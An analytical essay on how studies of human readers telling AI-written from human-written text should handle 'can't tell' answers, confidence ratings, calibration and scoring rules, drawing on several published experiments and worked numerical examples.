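The argument against forcing a choice comes from the study of perception, where people compare two faint lights or two tones. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that the field's nineteenth-century founders routinely let observers say they were undecided. The practice died out when signal detection theory arrived. Observers now usually have to pick one stimulus and guess when they can't tell, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana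 say produces an "inextricable mixture" of guesses and real judgements.

People don't guess evenly when forced to choose. Suppose two raters cannot distinguish human from machine text at all (d′ = 0). One is never undecided and has a single cut-off at 0.39. The other is undecided whenever the impression falls between −0.39 and 0.39, and always answers "human" when forced to choose.

| | "Human" | "Can't tell" | "Machine" |
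|---|---|---|---|
| Either rater, forced choice | 65% | not offered | 35% |
| Rater with a single cut-off, neutral answer offered | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Rater with an uncertain band, neutral answer offered | 35% | 30% | 35% |

A rater who believes that people wrote 65% of the texts and a rater who habitually says "human" when in doubt give the same answers on a yes/no form, and both match the crowd workers who read GPT-3's texts. The first rater's belief is wrong, since people wrote half the texts in Clark's study. Better information about what machines can write might correct it, while the second rater mostly needs to be allowed to say they are unsure. Clark's data can't show which kind of rater was more common.

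García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 observers with known cut-offs to test the value of a third answer. They had each observer compare stimuli both with and without an "undecided" option, then tried to recover the cut-offs from the answers. The estimates were close to the true cut-offs when the option was available but often far off when it wasn't, and estimates of the observers' sensitivity were also worse without it. The number of trials was the same in both cases.

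This simulation makes the option look more useful than it would be for texts. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana gave their simulated observers such wide bands of uncertainty that they were undecided at least 84% of the time when two stimuli were equally strong. Raters of short texts give the neutral answer in only 3% to 16% of judgements, so the option would remove far fewer guesses from the other answers. The simulation also assumes that people have a band of uncertainty. In the experiments with tilted patterns, a single cut-off explained 18 of 19 data sets better than a band did, and people without a band don't need a third answer.

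On balance, the case for letting raters record doubt looks stronger when they judge texts than when they give opinions. Few raters abuse the neutral answer, the forced answers it replaces contain little information, and it helps to expose a large lean, up to 15 points from an even split. This doesn't show that "can't tell" is the best way to record doubt.

### Choosing first, then saying how sure

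Researchers can also require a choice every time and then ask how confident the rater is. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers each saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. For each pair, they chose the text that was easier to read and the one they thought a human wrote, then said how confident they were in the second choice.

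Making raters choose a side and rate their confidence removes the easy way out that worries survey researchers, since an unsure rater still has to look for a reason to choose. It also answers much of the objection from perception research, because the confidence ratings show which answers were guesses. A researcher can set aside the least confident answers and see whether the lean toward "human" disappears. The researcher can also check whether those answers were right more than half the time, which would mean the raters knew slightly more than they thought. "Can't tell" answers don't allow this check.

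The four-strength scale records a rater's choice and confidence in one answer, but its lowest step, "possibly", covers everything from a fair suspicion to a blind guess. A separate confidence question should probably include a step labelled "just guessing", because otherwise raters have to decide for themselves what the lowest step means. The extra question takes time, which matters if raters tire after a few dozen texts.

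Some opinion surveys first let people say they are neutral, then ask which side they lean towards. The same approach with texts would give a "can't tell" share that researchers could compare with other studies, and would still collect a choice from everyone. Only unsure raters would have to answer twice, but they may stop choosing "can't tell" once they notice that it always leads to another question.

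The usefulness of confidence ratings also depends on how well raters judge their own accuracy. The Czech participants who received no feedback made most of their mistakes when they felt most certain, so discarding their least confident answers would have removed some of their better ones.

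## Do readers know when they can't tell?

A "can't tell" answer is useful only if raters choose it when they would otherwise be guessing. A rater who is guessing but feels sure will tick "human" or "machine" even if the form offers "can't tell". So the value of the option depends on how often raters are guessing and whether they notice.

### How often readers are right

Ramos searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Accuracy in the 30 studies ranged from 28%, for instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above chance. One came from 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified who wrote stories 66% of the time, and the other from 21 people who knew their chat partner might be an AI. Average accuracy was 58% for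 texts that readers use to judge the writer's competence, such as application statements and essays.

The "two of 24" figure makes readers look worse than they were, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each judged. By that method, a group of n raters is clearly above chance only if its accuracy exceeds 0.5 + 0.98/√n. That threshold is 72% for twenty raters and 94% for five. For two raters it is above 100%, so neither the poetry critics nor the two physical therapy raters, who were right 97% and 99% of the time, could have met it. More than half of the text studies had 21 raters or fewer.

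The search also missed relevant studies. Ramos sorted the 22,541 records by relevance and stopped after 1,200 because the last hundred had contained nothing suitable. Scopus also covers preprints and fast-moving computer science poorly. The thirty studies leave out the two 2025 experiments that are most informative about readers' confidence, one with American news articles and one with Czech texts. Ramos didn't pool the results because the studies differ too much, but several of the larger ones found accuracy close to 50%, including 53.2% for 151 consumers reading restaurant reviews and 49.9% for 60 trainee teachers reading school essays. Most people probably perform close to chance on most texts, but some groups clearly do better.

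### Five readers who could tell

The best of these groups consists of five freelancers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected 150 articles from eight American publications, such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, and had language models write 150 more from the same titles and subtitles. The five read sixty articles at a time, half of them machine-written, and never learned which of their answers were right. Their majority verdict was correct for 299 of the 300 articles.

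Russell's team found these people by starting with five readers of varied backgrounds. Four of them didn't use language models for writing and did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The team then recruited ten more people with experience like the fifth reader's and gave them five difficult articles. Those who got at least four right went on to the first set of sixty, and those who got at least 54 of the sixty right joined the group. Four of the ten qualified, so writing with ChatGPT a lot doesn't guarantee the skill. Because recruits needed high scores on the first set to join, the fair test is the other 240 articles, and the group's majority vote was wrong on one of them.

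The readers explained each answer in a paragraph. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The experts knew words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". One had noticed that models reuse the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appears in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Experts also pointed out that reporters keep writing "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". The four weaker readers misinterpreted some of the same features, taking any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a person.

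Everyone also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the first sixty articles, the weaker readers could hardly tell machine articles from human ones. They answered "machine" for 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones (a d′ of about 0.1), yet their average confidence was 4.03. The experts were nearly always right, with a d′ above 3, and their average confidence was 4.39, about a third of a point higher.

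The experts' confidence did fall when the articles got harder.

| Who wrote the machine articles | Average accuracy of the five | Average confidence | Majority's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 4.39 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 4.38 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 4.48 | 0 |
| o1-Pro | 88% | 4.21 | 1 |
| o1-Pro, told which signs to avoid | 83% | lower, with 15.1% of ratings at 1 | 0 |

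(The accuracies follow from the five readers' separate hit rates and false-alarm rates.)

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from one reader, who treated contractions and slang as proof of a human author. That reader missed 25 of o1-Pro's 30 articles in the fourth set and all 30 in the fifth, while the other four readers were about as accurate as before. The averages are therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear. If all five readers became less sure, four of them lost confidence without losing much accuracy, and we can't tell from the averages whether the reader who missed those articles noticed anything wrong.

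These articles averaged 600 to 800 words, so the result only partly applies to short fragments. If clues added up like independent evidence, a d′ of 3.3 at 640 words would fall to about 1.3 at 100 words, and accuracy would fall to about 74%, which is still better than most readers manage. Clues within an article overlap, so the real loss may be smaller.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely raters' stated confidence matches how often they are right. To check it, a researcher groups a rater's answers by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. Suppose two raters each judge 100 fragments, half of them machine-generated, and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

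| Stated confidence | Calibrated rater: answers | Of which right | Overconfident rater: answers | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 90% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 60 | 41 (68%) |
| All | 100 | 64 | 100 | 64 |

Both raters are right 64 times out of 100, but the first is 64% sure on average and the second 80% sure. A common summary is the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. It is 0 for the first rater and 0.16 for the second.

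If both raters can answer "can't tell" and do so whenever they are less than 60% sure, the calibrated rater gives that answer for 50% of the texts and the overconfident rater for 10%. Someone comparing these shares would conclude that the overconfident rater found the texts much easier, even though both raters had the same ability and read the same texts.

The two-cut-off model gives the same result. An overconfident rater overestimates their d′. Under the 60% rule, half the width of the uncertain band is 0.405/d′, so the rater's band is too narrow. The table's figures hold if the band stays centred on the true midpoint.

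| True d′ | Can't-tell share if the rater knows it | If the rater believes it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 21% |

In the last column, the can't-tell share depends on how well raters believe they can tell the texts apart, and hardly at all on how well they actually can. Readers of GPT-3's news articles behaved this way. Under the 60% rule, their uncertain band, about 0.2 wide, would mean they believed their d′ was about 4, enough to be right 98% of the time. Hardly anyone can have believed that, so they were probably also willing to guess. The can't-tell share alone can't distinguish overconfidence from willingness to guess, but a separate confidence rating can, because someone who is willing to guess has no reason to claim certainty.

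Most studies record confidence in verbal or numbered steps instead of percentages, and nobody knows what percentage a rater means by "5 out of 7". Researchers therefore usually check only whether accuracy rises from one step to the next, which is a weaker test.

### "Neither" answers to eight Japanese texts

Similarly, if raters know when they are guessing, they should choose the neutral answer most often for texts that other raters classify no better than chance. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports the data needed to test this. Zaitsu and colleagues showed 403 Japanese adults eight comments on government policy, seven by different AI systems and one by a person. The middle option on their scale was "neither".

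| Author | "Neither" | Right answers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.9% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 | 11.7% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 12.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 49% |
| Gemini | 14.1% | 49% |
| A person | 6.9% | 49% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11.7% | 38% |
| o1 | 15.1% | 30% |

The share of readers who answered "neither" had no visible relation to how well the other readers did. It was about 13% both for the two AI texts that split readers evenly and for the other five. The human text got the fewest "neither" answers, yet 193 people called it AI and 182 called it human. Readers were typically "somewhat confident" about that text and "not very confident" about the others. The text by o1 fooled the most people, and they were more confident about it than about GPT-4o's.

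The human row describes a single comment, since there was only one text from each source, and another comment might have drawn more doubt. An even split can also arise when readers have strong but opposing impressions. These readers don't think they are guessing, but to anyone using their answers, the result is the same as if they were. Zaitsu's team also found that some participants chose "neither" often and others hardly ever, and that people differed more in this than in their tendency to answer "human". This fits the idea that choosing "neither" has a lot to do with the rater's temperament.

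### What feedback changed

People normally judge texts without finding out whether they were right, so they have little chance to discover that their ideas about machine writing are wrong. In their experiment with 254 Czech speakers, Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested whether finding out would help. They first released the study as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* and later published it as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*.

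The texts came from a collection of Czech writing and speech that includes fiction, blogs and conversation. GPT-4o was given the first 500 words of each text and told to continue in the same manner and style. It always picked the most likely token. The team then paired about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation with about 100 words of the real one, which gave 672 pairs. Most readers were students or other volunteers from a university's participant pool, with an average age of 24. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. A random half were told after every pair whether they had been right and which text was whose. The others saw their results only at the end.

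| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| Margin of error (95%) | 52.0% to 58.7% | 62.4% to 67.8% |
| Average confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of being right, per step of confidence | −13% | +9% |
| Change in the odds of being right, per further pair | −1% | +5% |

(The last two rows come from a statistical model that holds other factors constant. The +9% and the −1% are small enough to be chance.)

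Readers who got no feedback were less accurate when they were more confident. Other things being equal, their odds of a correct answer were less than half as high at confidence 7 as at confidence 1. At low confidence, readers with and without feedback were about equally accurate. From about confidence 5 upwards, the feedback group did better. The gap was widest at confidence 7, where readers without feedback were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

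The likely cause is the readers' habit of crediting the more readable passage to the human. They usually found GPT-4o's passage more readable, so someone who always followed this rule would have been right only about 30% of the time. The rule gives a clear answer for nearly every pair, so readers who use it feel that they know. Several readers in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, and "can't tell" would have described them badly, because they had some ability to tell the passages apart but reversed the labels.

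Feedback weakened readers' tendency to take the more readable passage as the human one, but did not remove it. When the human passage was the more readable one, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high for readers without feedback, and about three and a half times as high for readers with it, as when it was not. Readers without feedback also expected machines to sound static and formal, and did better on pairs where GPT-4o's passage fit that description. In the feedback group, that expectation made little difference and nobody was consistently wrong.

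The title of the first version continues "or at least learn when they can't", which goes slightly further than the data support. The two groups' confidence slopes differ by about three standard errors, which is good evidence that feedback stopped readers from being most wrong when they were most sure. But the rise in accuracy with confidence within the feedback group could be chance, so there is weaker evidence that these readers' low confidence ratings now picked out their guesses.

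Feedback also didn't change average confidence. If the form had offered "can't tell", the two groups would probably have used it about equally often, although one was ten percentage points more accurate. An ideal rater who chose only when at least 60% sure would have declined to choose for about 86% of the pairs at the less accurate group's level of ability, and 37% at the more accurate group's.

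Learning may have been easier because the model always took the most likely token, which tends to make text repetitive. In the paper's example pair, GPT-4o has a mushroom expert begin four sentences in a row with "I love". Readers can pick up a pattern like that within a few rounds, and they might learn less from a model that wrote with more variety.

How often the Czech readers used AI made no difference to their accuracy. This seems to contradict the result with the five freelancers, but the Czech survey didn't ask what people used language models for, and the Czech passages were much shorter. One of the four weak readers in Russell's study used ChatGPT every day, though not for writing, and editing a model's prose probably teaches things that asking it questions doesn't. In the slider study by Loth and colleagues, readers who said they were familiar with fake news did judge the source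 of texts better (a correlation of 0.35). But machines wrote about 98% of the fragments, so familiarity might only have made readers more suspicious.

### Confident judges in other studies

Confidence ratings can be informative even when there is no right answer. For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach had 21 people write opinion pieces on remote work with access to a chatbot, and warned twelve of them that detection software would scan their work. Judges then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the "human" one. They chose the warned writer 54% of the time overall, and 57% to 58% of the time when they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Judges therefore agreed with one another slightly more when they were confident, presumably because they were responding to something in the texts.

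The confident judges were not more accurate in any ordinary sense, since most writers in both groups had pasted the chatbot's words nearly unchanged. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall preference shrinks to about 52%, which could easily be chance. Some of the confident judges may have recognised the only writer who worked alone.

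With photographs, people seem to have a better idea of when they are right. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) studied real and AI-generated pictures as legal evidence and found that accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence 2 to 82% at confidence 7, the top of the scale. The paper calls this well calibrated, although the calibration error was 0.20, larger than the overconfident rater's 0.16 in the worked example. The ratings rank the answers roughly correctly, which is enough to discard the doubtful ones, but they are a poor guide to the actual chance of being right.

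Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) showed the opposite pattern. They heard recordings like those phone fraudsters might play, and were right 37.5% of the time while mostly reporting moderate to high confidence. None was consistently unsure. The researchers had made the artificial voices imitate the cues that listeners rely on, so their confidence came from cues that no longer separated people from machines. The Czech readers who trusted readability had much the same problem. Confidence is useful as long as the cue behind it works, but people can't notice when it stops working. Just over half the listeners, however, said their confidence fell during the task, so exposure alone may produce some doubt.

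Language models differ just as widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the person who had written a text, a harder task than telling human from machine, and to state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 understated how often they were right, and only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average but right 5% of the time. If a program reported "can't tell" whenever a model's confidence fell below a fixed level, it would withhold some correct answers from the Claude models and let through many wrong ones from DeepSeek.

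## How should "can't tell" answers be counted?

A "can't tell" answer is neither right nor wrong, so it has no obvious place in a calculation of accuracy. Some researchers drop these answers, as OpenAI's did with "I don't know" answers in their test of GPT-3's news articles. Others keep them in the total, which amounts to counting them as wrong. A researcher can also give each one half a point, count them all as "human" or all as "machine", or report them as a third outcome beside right and wrong.

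Counting "can't tell" answers as wrong, rather than excluding them, can change accuracy by several percentage points. The LinkedIn readers' accuracy was 49% with every "don't know" counted as wrong and about 56.5% with those answers excluded.

### One set of answers, six scores

The chat-team study by Yan and colleagues reports the counts needed to compare the rules. For AI teammates, the answers were 217 "AI", 358 "Human" and 110 "Not sure". For human teammates, they were 245, 495 and 147. Of the 1,572 answers, 712 (217 + 495) were right, 603 (358 + 245) were wrong and 257 were undecided.

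| What to do with "Not sure" | Sum | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 712 / 1,315 | 54.1% | 0.12 |
| Count it as wrong | 712 / 1,572 | 45.3% | −0.33 |
| Count it as half right | (712 + 128.5) / 1,572 | 53.5% | 0.10 |
| Fold it into "Human" | (217 + 495 + 147) / 1,572 | 54.6% | 0.12 |
| Fold it into "AI" | (217 + 110 + 495) / 1,572 | 52.3% | 0.09 |
| Count it as right | (712 + 257) / 1,572 | 61.6% | 0.54 |

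The last rule is useful only as an upper limit on accuracy. Accuracy would be 45.3% if every "can't tell" answer were counted as wrong and 61.6% if every one were counted as correct. The gap between these limits always equals the share of "can't tell" answers, so it is small when few raters choose that option.

Someone who called every teammate human without reading any messages would have scored 887/1,572 = 56.4%, better than the raters did under any rule except counting "can't tell" as correct. Human teammates outnumbered AI ones, so a lean towards "Human" raised accuracy. The raters who took a side chose "Human" 65% of the time, and a person guessing at random in that proportion would have been right 51.9% of the time. The lean therefore explains much of the gap between 50% and their 54.1% accuracy. Averaging the accuracy on AI teammates (217/575 = 37.7%) and on human ones (495/740 = 66.9%)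 removes this advantage and gives 52.3%.

The sensitivity d′ varies much less between counting rules. With "Not sure" answers dropped, the hit rate is 37.7% and the false-alarm rate is 245/740 = 33.1%, so d′ is −0.312 + 0.437 = 0.125. Half credit splits the "Not sure" answers evenly between the two sides, which gives rates of 272/685 and 318.5/887 and a d′ of 0.10. All four rules that treat a "Not sure" answer the same way for both kinds of teammate give a d′ between 0.09 and 0.12.

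The other two rules treat "Not sure" differently depending on whether the teammate was an AI or a person. Counting it as wrong turns it into "Human" when the teammate was an AI and "AI" when the teammate was a person, as if the raters had known the right answer and chosen the other one. The resulting d′ of −0.33 is an artefact of the scoring, and so is the 0.54 from the other rule.

A single paper can count "can't tell" answers in several ways. Yan and colleagues write that they did not force "Not sure" into either category. But they calculated their hit rate by dividing the 217 AI teammates that were correctly identified by all 685 AI teammates, and they calculated the false-alarm rate the same way. This has the same effect as counting "Not sure" as "Human". They dropped those answers from a regression on what makes people suspect an AI, and they placed "Not sure" halfway between "AI" and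 "Human" when comparing how similarly raters had judged different teammates. Each choice is defensible for its purpose, and none changes the conclusion here, because the raters had almost no ability to tell AI from human teammates.

### What each rule takes for granted

Dropping the "can't tell" answers assumes that raters would have done as well on those texts as on the rest, which is unlikely if they skipped the hard ones. It also rewards caution, since a rater who answers "can't tell" on 99 texts and labels one correctly scores 100%.

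Half credit assumes that an undecided rater would have guessed no better than chance. It is equivalent to the old correction for guessing in true-false tests, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Here that gives 712 − 603 = 109, or 6.9% of 1,572. Rescaling this so that −100% becomes 0 and +100% becomes 1 gives (1 + 0.069)/2 = 53.5%, the same as the half-credit figure. The two rules always agree after this rescaling because they are the same formula rearranged.

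So the objections to the exam rule apply here too. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, critics have complained since 1920 that the rule assumes examinees either know the answer or guess blindly, when many have partial knowledge. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a paper on tests of autism knowledge, raises the related worry that a "don't know" answer hides what the person does know. For short texts, the loss is probably small. The rater in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1 and an uncertain band 0.6 wide, would have been right on 54% of the texts in that band if forced to choose, so half credit would understate their accuracy by less than a percentage point.

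Forcing people to choose has a drawback too. *The don't know option in progress testing*, on exams that medical students sit repeatedly during their training, describes a trade-off between bias and random error. Students who may decline to answer differ in how readily they do so, which biases the scores, while students who must answer add random error by guessing. This error is small in a large study. If the 257 undecided raters in the chat teams had tossed coins, accuracy would have been within about one percentage point of 53.5% in 95% of cases. The error matters much more for one person's score on a few dozen texts.

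Counting "can't tell" answers as wrong distorts accuracy the most, because it lowers the chance level. A rater who says "can't tell" for a share u of the texts and guesses on the others will score (1 − u)/2 on average, not 50%. For the chat teams that is 41.8%, so an accuracy of 45.3% is slightly better than guessing, even though it is below 50%.

Counting "can't tell" answers as wrong may have made the results of a recent analysis misleading. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 390 of the 403 Japanese readers in their earlier survey, scoring "neither" as incorrect. Readers were right about the AI texts 43.7% of the time and about the one human text 45.4% of the time. The researchers then sorted the readers into four groups by how they explained their judgements. Two groups scored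 reliably below 50%, including one of 61 people who mostly gave no reason ("Just a feeling") and were right 41% of the time.

But readers in that survey answered "neither" about 12% of the time, so pure guessing would have scored about 44%, close to the whole sample's score. A group that guessed and answered "neither" 18% of the time would score 41%. People who explained their answers with "I don't know" might well choose "neither" that often. So this group may have been guessing like many of the others but admitting it more often.

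Folding "can't tell" into "human" or "machine" makes sense when the practical setting has a default. A moderator who removes only the comments that look machine-written leaves the doubtful ones up, so "can't tell" has the same consequence as "human". For an examiner who calls in every student whose essay raises any doubt, it has the same consequence as "machine". Without such a default, the choice between the two is arbitrary.

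Reporting "can't tell" as a third outcome requires no assumptions, but it doesn't give a single score. It becomes hard to avoid when the middle category is large. Ji and colleagues' annotators gave 106 right labels, no wrong ones and 94 "undecided" labels to their 200 texts. Their accuracy is 100% if the undecided texts are dropped, 53% if they count as wrong and 76.5% if they get half credit. Counting them all as "human" gives 60.5%, and counting them all as "machine" gives 92.5%. None of these figures alone would give a reader a fair idea of the results.

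### When the rule picks the winner

Developers often use these judgements to compare text generators, and the better generator is the one whose texts raters less often identify as machine-generated. Suppose 200 people each judge one text by generator A, and another 200 each judge one by generator B.

| | "Machine" | "Can't tell" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by A | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Texts by B | 90 | 20 | 90 |

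All the texts are machine-written, so counting "can't tell" as wrong and folding it into "human" come to the same thing.

| Rule | A identified | B identified | Harder to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "can't tell" | 80/140 = 57% | 90/180 = 50% | B |
| Count it as wrong, or as "human" | 80/200 = 40% | 90/200 = 45% | A |
| Count it as half right | 110/200 = 55% | 100/200 = 50% | B |
| Fold it into "machine" | 140/200 = 70% | 110/200 = 55% | B |

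Judgements of human texts would help to interpret this, but might not settle it. If raters called human texts "machine" 35% of the time and "human" 45% of the time, then B's texts pass as human as often as human texts do, although raters also call them "machine" more often. Raters call A's texts "machine" less often, but many can't tell. A company that mainly fears complaints about machine-written text would prefer A, and one that wants readers to believe a human wrote the text would prefer B. This difference is visible in the three percentages but not in any single score.

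The way ties are counted has also changed the order of systems in a real competition. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) examined a contest between translation programs in which judges ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst and could declare ties. The official score was the share of comparisons that a program won or tied. On the English-to-Czech task, a research system, CU-Bojar, scored 65.6% and a commercial one, PC-Trans, scored 62.1%. Counting only outright wins put PC-Trans ahead, 49.4% to 45.0%. Each system took part in about 1,500 comparisons, so luck is an unlikely explanation. CU-Bojar tied about a fifth of the time and PC-Trans about an eighth, so counting ties as wins favoured CU-Bojar and counting them as losses favoured PC-Trans.

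Bojar and colleagues recommend dropping ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. On their figures, that gives 56.7% for CU-Bojar and 56.6% for PC-Trans, which is almost no difference. This advice suits translation contests better than authorship studies. A tie between two translations favours neither, so dropping it loses little information about which is better. But a "can't tell" answer can be informative about a text's source, since most of Ji's undecided texts were machine-written.

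In the Japanese survey, the order of two models also depends on how "neither" answers are counted. Readers identified the text by Claude 3.5 slightly more often than the one by Llama 3.1 if "neither" counts as wrong (56.8% and 55.8%), but slightly less often if those answers are excluded (64.3% and 64.8%). The two texts differ by only four right answers, so the reversal is only a reason not to read anything into such small gaps.

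### Doubt is not disagreement

Suppose ten raters all answer "can't tell" about one text, while another text gets five confident "human" answers and five confident "machine" answers. If "human" scores 1, "machine" 0 and "can't tell" 0.5, both texts average 0.5 and would look equally ambiguous in a study that reports only averages. But the first text's raters are all unsure, while the second text's raters are all confident and half of them are wrong.

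Raters do split like this when they have to choose. For *Judge the Judges* (2019), Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues gathered 1,800 Amazon reviews of books, films and electronics and generated another 1,800 with twelve programs, all now long obsolete. Each of 900 crowd workers labelled ten human and ten machine-written reviews "real" or "fake", with no neutral option. Every review got five votes.

| | Single votes | Majority of five |
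|---|---|---|
| Human reviews labelled "real" | 79.0% | 88.3% |
| Machine reviews labelled "fake" | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| All reviews, right answers | 66.6% | 72.6% |

Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. Since 62% of all votes were "real", two workers voting at random in those proportions would have agreed 53% of the time. About 66% of actual pairs agreed, and the remaining third disagreed. With five votes per review, at most six of the ten pairs can disagree (in a three-to-two split), so more than half of the reviews must have drawn at least one dissenting vote.

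Pooling the votes helped, but less than it would have if the votes had been independent. If the five votes on a human review were independent and each was right 79% of the time, the majority would be right 93% of the time. It was right 88% of the time, so some human reviews must have looked fake to most of the people who read them, and more votes of the same kind would not have corrected the majority on those reviews. Pooling could help little with machine reviews, because single votes on them were barely better than chance.

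Gârbacea and colleagues can't separate doubt from conviction, because workers had to vote even when they had no idea. The Japanese survey makes this possible, at least for its one human-written comment, where few readers answered "neither" and opinion still split almost evenly. A researcher can keep the two apart by reporting, for each text, both the share of can't-tell answers and the split among readers who took a side.

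Measures of agreement usually treat "can't tell" as one more category, so ten raters who share the same doubt count as agreeing perfectly. The correction for chance can also mislead. The translation contest assumed that a win, a loss and a tie were equally likely, so that random judges would agree a third of the time. But judges declared ties in only 16.8% of comparisons, and when Bojar and colleagues used the real proportions, the agreement statistic fell from 0.487 to 0.454. The error can be larger when raters judge whether texts are machine-generated. If they say "human" 45% of the time, "machine" 45% and "can't tell" 10%, random answers would match 41.5% of the time. Two raters who match on half the texts then have a kappa of 0.15, compared with 0.25 if the three answers are assumed to be equally likely.

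### What a report should state

Few studies give enough information for anyone to redo these sums. A report on human judgements of generated text should include:

- Every kind of answer, counted separately for human and machine texts. Yan's six counts were enough for every rule above, whereas OpenAI's single "I don't know" percentage for each model is not.
- The rule for doubtful answers, including whether they stay in the denominator, and the score that guessing would earn under that rule.
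- The mix of human and machine texts, and what the raters knew about it. The score of someone who always gives the more common answer belongs next to the accuracy.
- The number of raters per text and of texts per rater, with results for individual raters. Ramos found that most of the studies in the review gave only one percentage for all answers together, and so had to assume that the raters within each study were much alike.
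- Results for a deliberately bad generator. Raters who miss its mistakes too, or say "can't tell" about them, are probably not reading. Gârbacea and colleagues had something similar in a Google model that had never seen a product review, and their raters duly placed it towards the bottom.
- Intervals that allow for the same people and the same texts turning up again and again.

Individual results also need to be based on enough answers. Yan and colleagues calculated a d′ for each participant to see whether there were a few good detectors despite the poor average, and found values clustered around zero. But with their formula, a participant who judged one AI and one human could only score −1.35, 0 or 1.35, so a good detector would have been hard to recognise.

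Answers that share a rater or a text tend to resemble each other, which widens the confidence intervals. Suppose 100 raters each judge the same 25 texts. If the 2,500 answers were independent, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% would be about two points. But if whether an answer is right has a correlation of 0.05 between two answers by the same rater, and also between two answers about the same text, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 + 99 × 0.05 = 7.15. The 2,500 answers then give about as much precision as 350 independent ones, and the margin is more than five points. Most of the increase comes from the texts, because there are only 25 of them, so adding raters would barely narrow the interval compared with adding texts. A simple way to get a realistic interval is to resample whole raters and whole texts instead of single answers.

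In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, the judges' 54% preference for writers who had been warned depends heavily on a single writer. The paper treats its 1,999 judgements as independent, which gives a margin of about 2.2 points and makes the preference look more secure than it is.

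## Does a large "can't tell" share mean the text is good?

Developers who test a text generator on readers often want to use the results to grade its writing. They reason that a language model learns to imitate human writing, so more doubt among readers means a better imitation and therefore a better text.

A large "can't tell" share doesn't by itself show that the text is good. If machine text matched human writing perfectly, readers would have to guess, and candid ones would say so, but readers can also be unsure for other reasons. Text can also imitate human writing well without being well written.

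### Texts too plain to show who wrote them

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, tested a program that wrote headlines for news stories. Some of its headlines, such as "Nadal pulls out of Sydney International", were essentially impossible to tell from a journalist's. The program also wrote that two new vaccines "were effective against go-it-alone study says". It did well on the tennis story because there are few ways to word such a headline, and most of them are easy.

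The mix of texts in a test can therefore decide the result. Suppose a generator writes plain headlines so well that readers can only guess, and all others so badly that readers always spot them. If 80% of the headlines in the test are plain, readers will be right 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% of the time, and the generator will look nearly human. If only 20% are plain, readers will be right 90% of the time. A researcher can check for this by adding texts from a deliberately bad generator. If readers are just as unsure about those, the texts are too plain to distinguish good generators from bad ones.

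### The share for human texts

Readers also doubt texts that people wrote. Joos's LinkedIn readers answered "don't know" about the untouched posts only a little less often than about the AI-altered ones, so the alterations did not cause most of that doubt. A generator that matched human writing perfectly would draw the same share of "can't tell" answers as human texts do, and a much larger share suggests that its texts differ from human ones. Ji's annotators, for example, put most of the machine texts and few of the human ones in their "undecided" group.

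The other answers have to match too. Suppose readers judge human texts and the texts of three generators.

| | "Human" | "Can't tell" | "Machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Generator A | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Generator B | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Generator C | 40% | 15% | 45% |

Generator B has the largest share of "can't tell" answers and the smallest share of "machine" answers, but only A's texts get the same mix of answers as human texts. If half the texts came from people and half from B, three out of four "can't tell" answers would be about B's texts. C has the same "can't tell" share as the human texts, although readers often identify its texts as machine-generated.

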